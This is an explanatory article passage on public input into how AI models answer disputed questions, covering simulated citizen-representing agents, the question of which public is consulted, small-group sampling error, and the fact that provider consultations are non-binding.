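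Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Even the "direct" discussion included no other people, so the study can't show how an agent compares with a real citizens' assembly.

In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the budget if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also did better if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than on models from four other companies. People who can write better instructions or pay for a better model might therefore get more say.

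Anthis and colleagues had first asked the agents to write policy statements instead of budgets. The simulated citizens were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Real people are harder to please, but a vague statement can win wide approval because it decides very little. "The AI should be fair about abortion" would probably pass almost any vote, and a provider could then interpret "fair" however it liked.

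### Whose public?

Anthropic consulted only Americans. OpenAI's participants all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Even with a fairer sample, a worldwide majority could overrule every resident of a small country.

Suppose 80% of the 50 million people in one country want abortion to be legal, and 20% of the 200 million in another do. Across both countries, 32% support it. If the majority of the combined public set the default, users in the first country would get an answer that 80% of them reject. Separate national defaults would avoid this, but they would also give each government an obvious place to apply pressure.

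Which public should be consulted depends on the decision. A model could describe each country's abortion laws and debates to people who live there, while using the same standard of evidence everywhere. People displaced by a war have a stronger claim to be heard on whether it is a genocide than a random sample of the world's population does, though they don't have a right to dictate the answer.

A sample of 1,000 people also includes too few members of small groups to measure their opinions accurately. A minority that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in the sample, and the margin of error for their opinions would be roughly 31 percentage points. Organisers who want to know what such a group thinks have to deliberately recruit more of its members.

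### Advice that a provider can ignore

None of these exercises required a provider to do anything. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier projects, in which people "provide input, but they are not empowered to influence the final configuration" of the model. Meta, by contrast, has to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts.

An American law that forced providers to adopt the public's rules would probably conflict with the First Amendment. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) makes this argument about regulating the contents of AI constitutions in general. The political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). Her subject is how fast companies should develop AI, but a similar assembly could consider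 how models answer disputed questions. It would still depend on providers to act on its conclusions.

Providers should sometimes refuse to follow a public vote. If most participants voted that vaccines cause autism, a model that followed them would be wrong. The public has a better claim to decide matters that evidence can't settle, such as which views on abortion a model should list, when it should volunteer an opinion, and whether it may use what it remembers about a user's politics.

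Before the vote, a provider could announce which decisions it was handing over and what level of support would be enough, and promise to publish its reasons for every proposal it rejected. If Anthropic had made that promise in 2023, it would have had to explain why it added the principle on disability to Claude's constitution but not the public's other new ideas.
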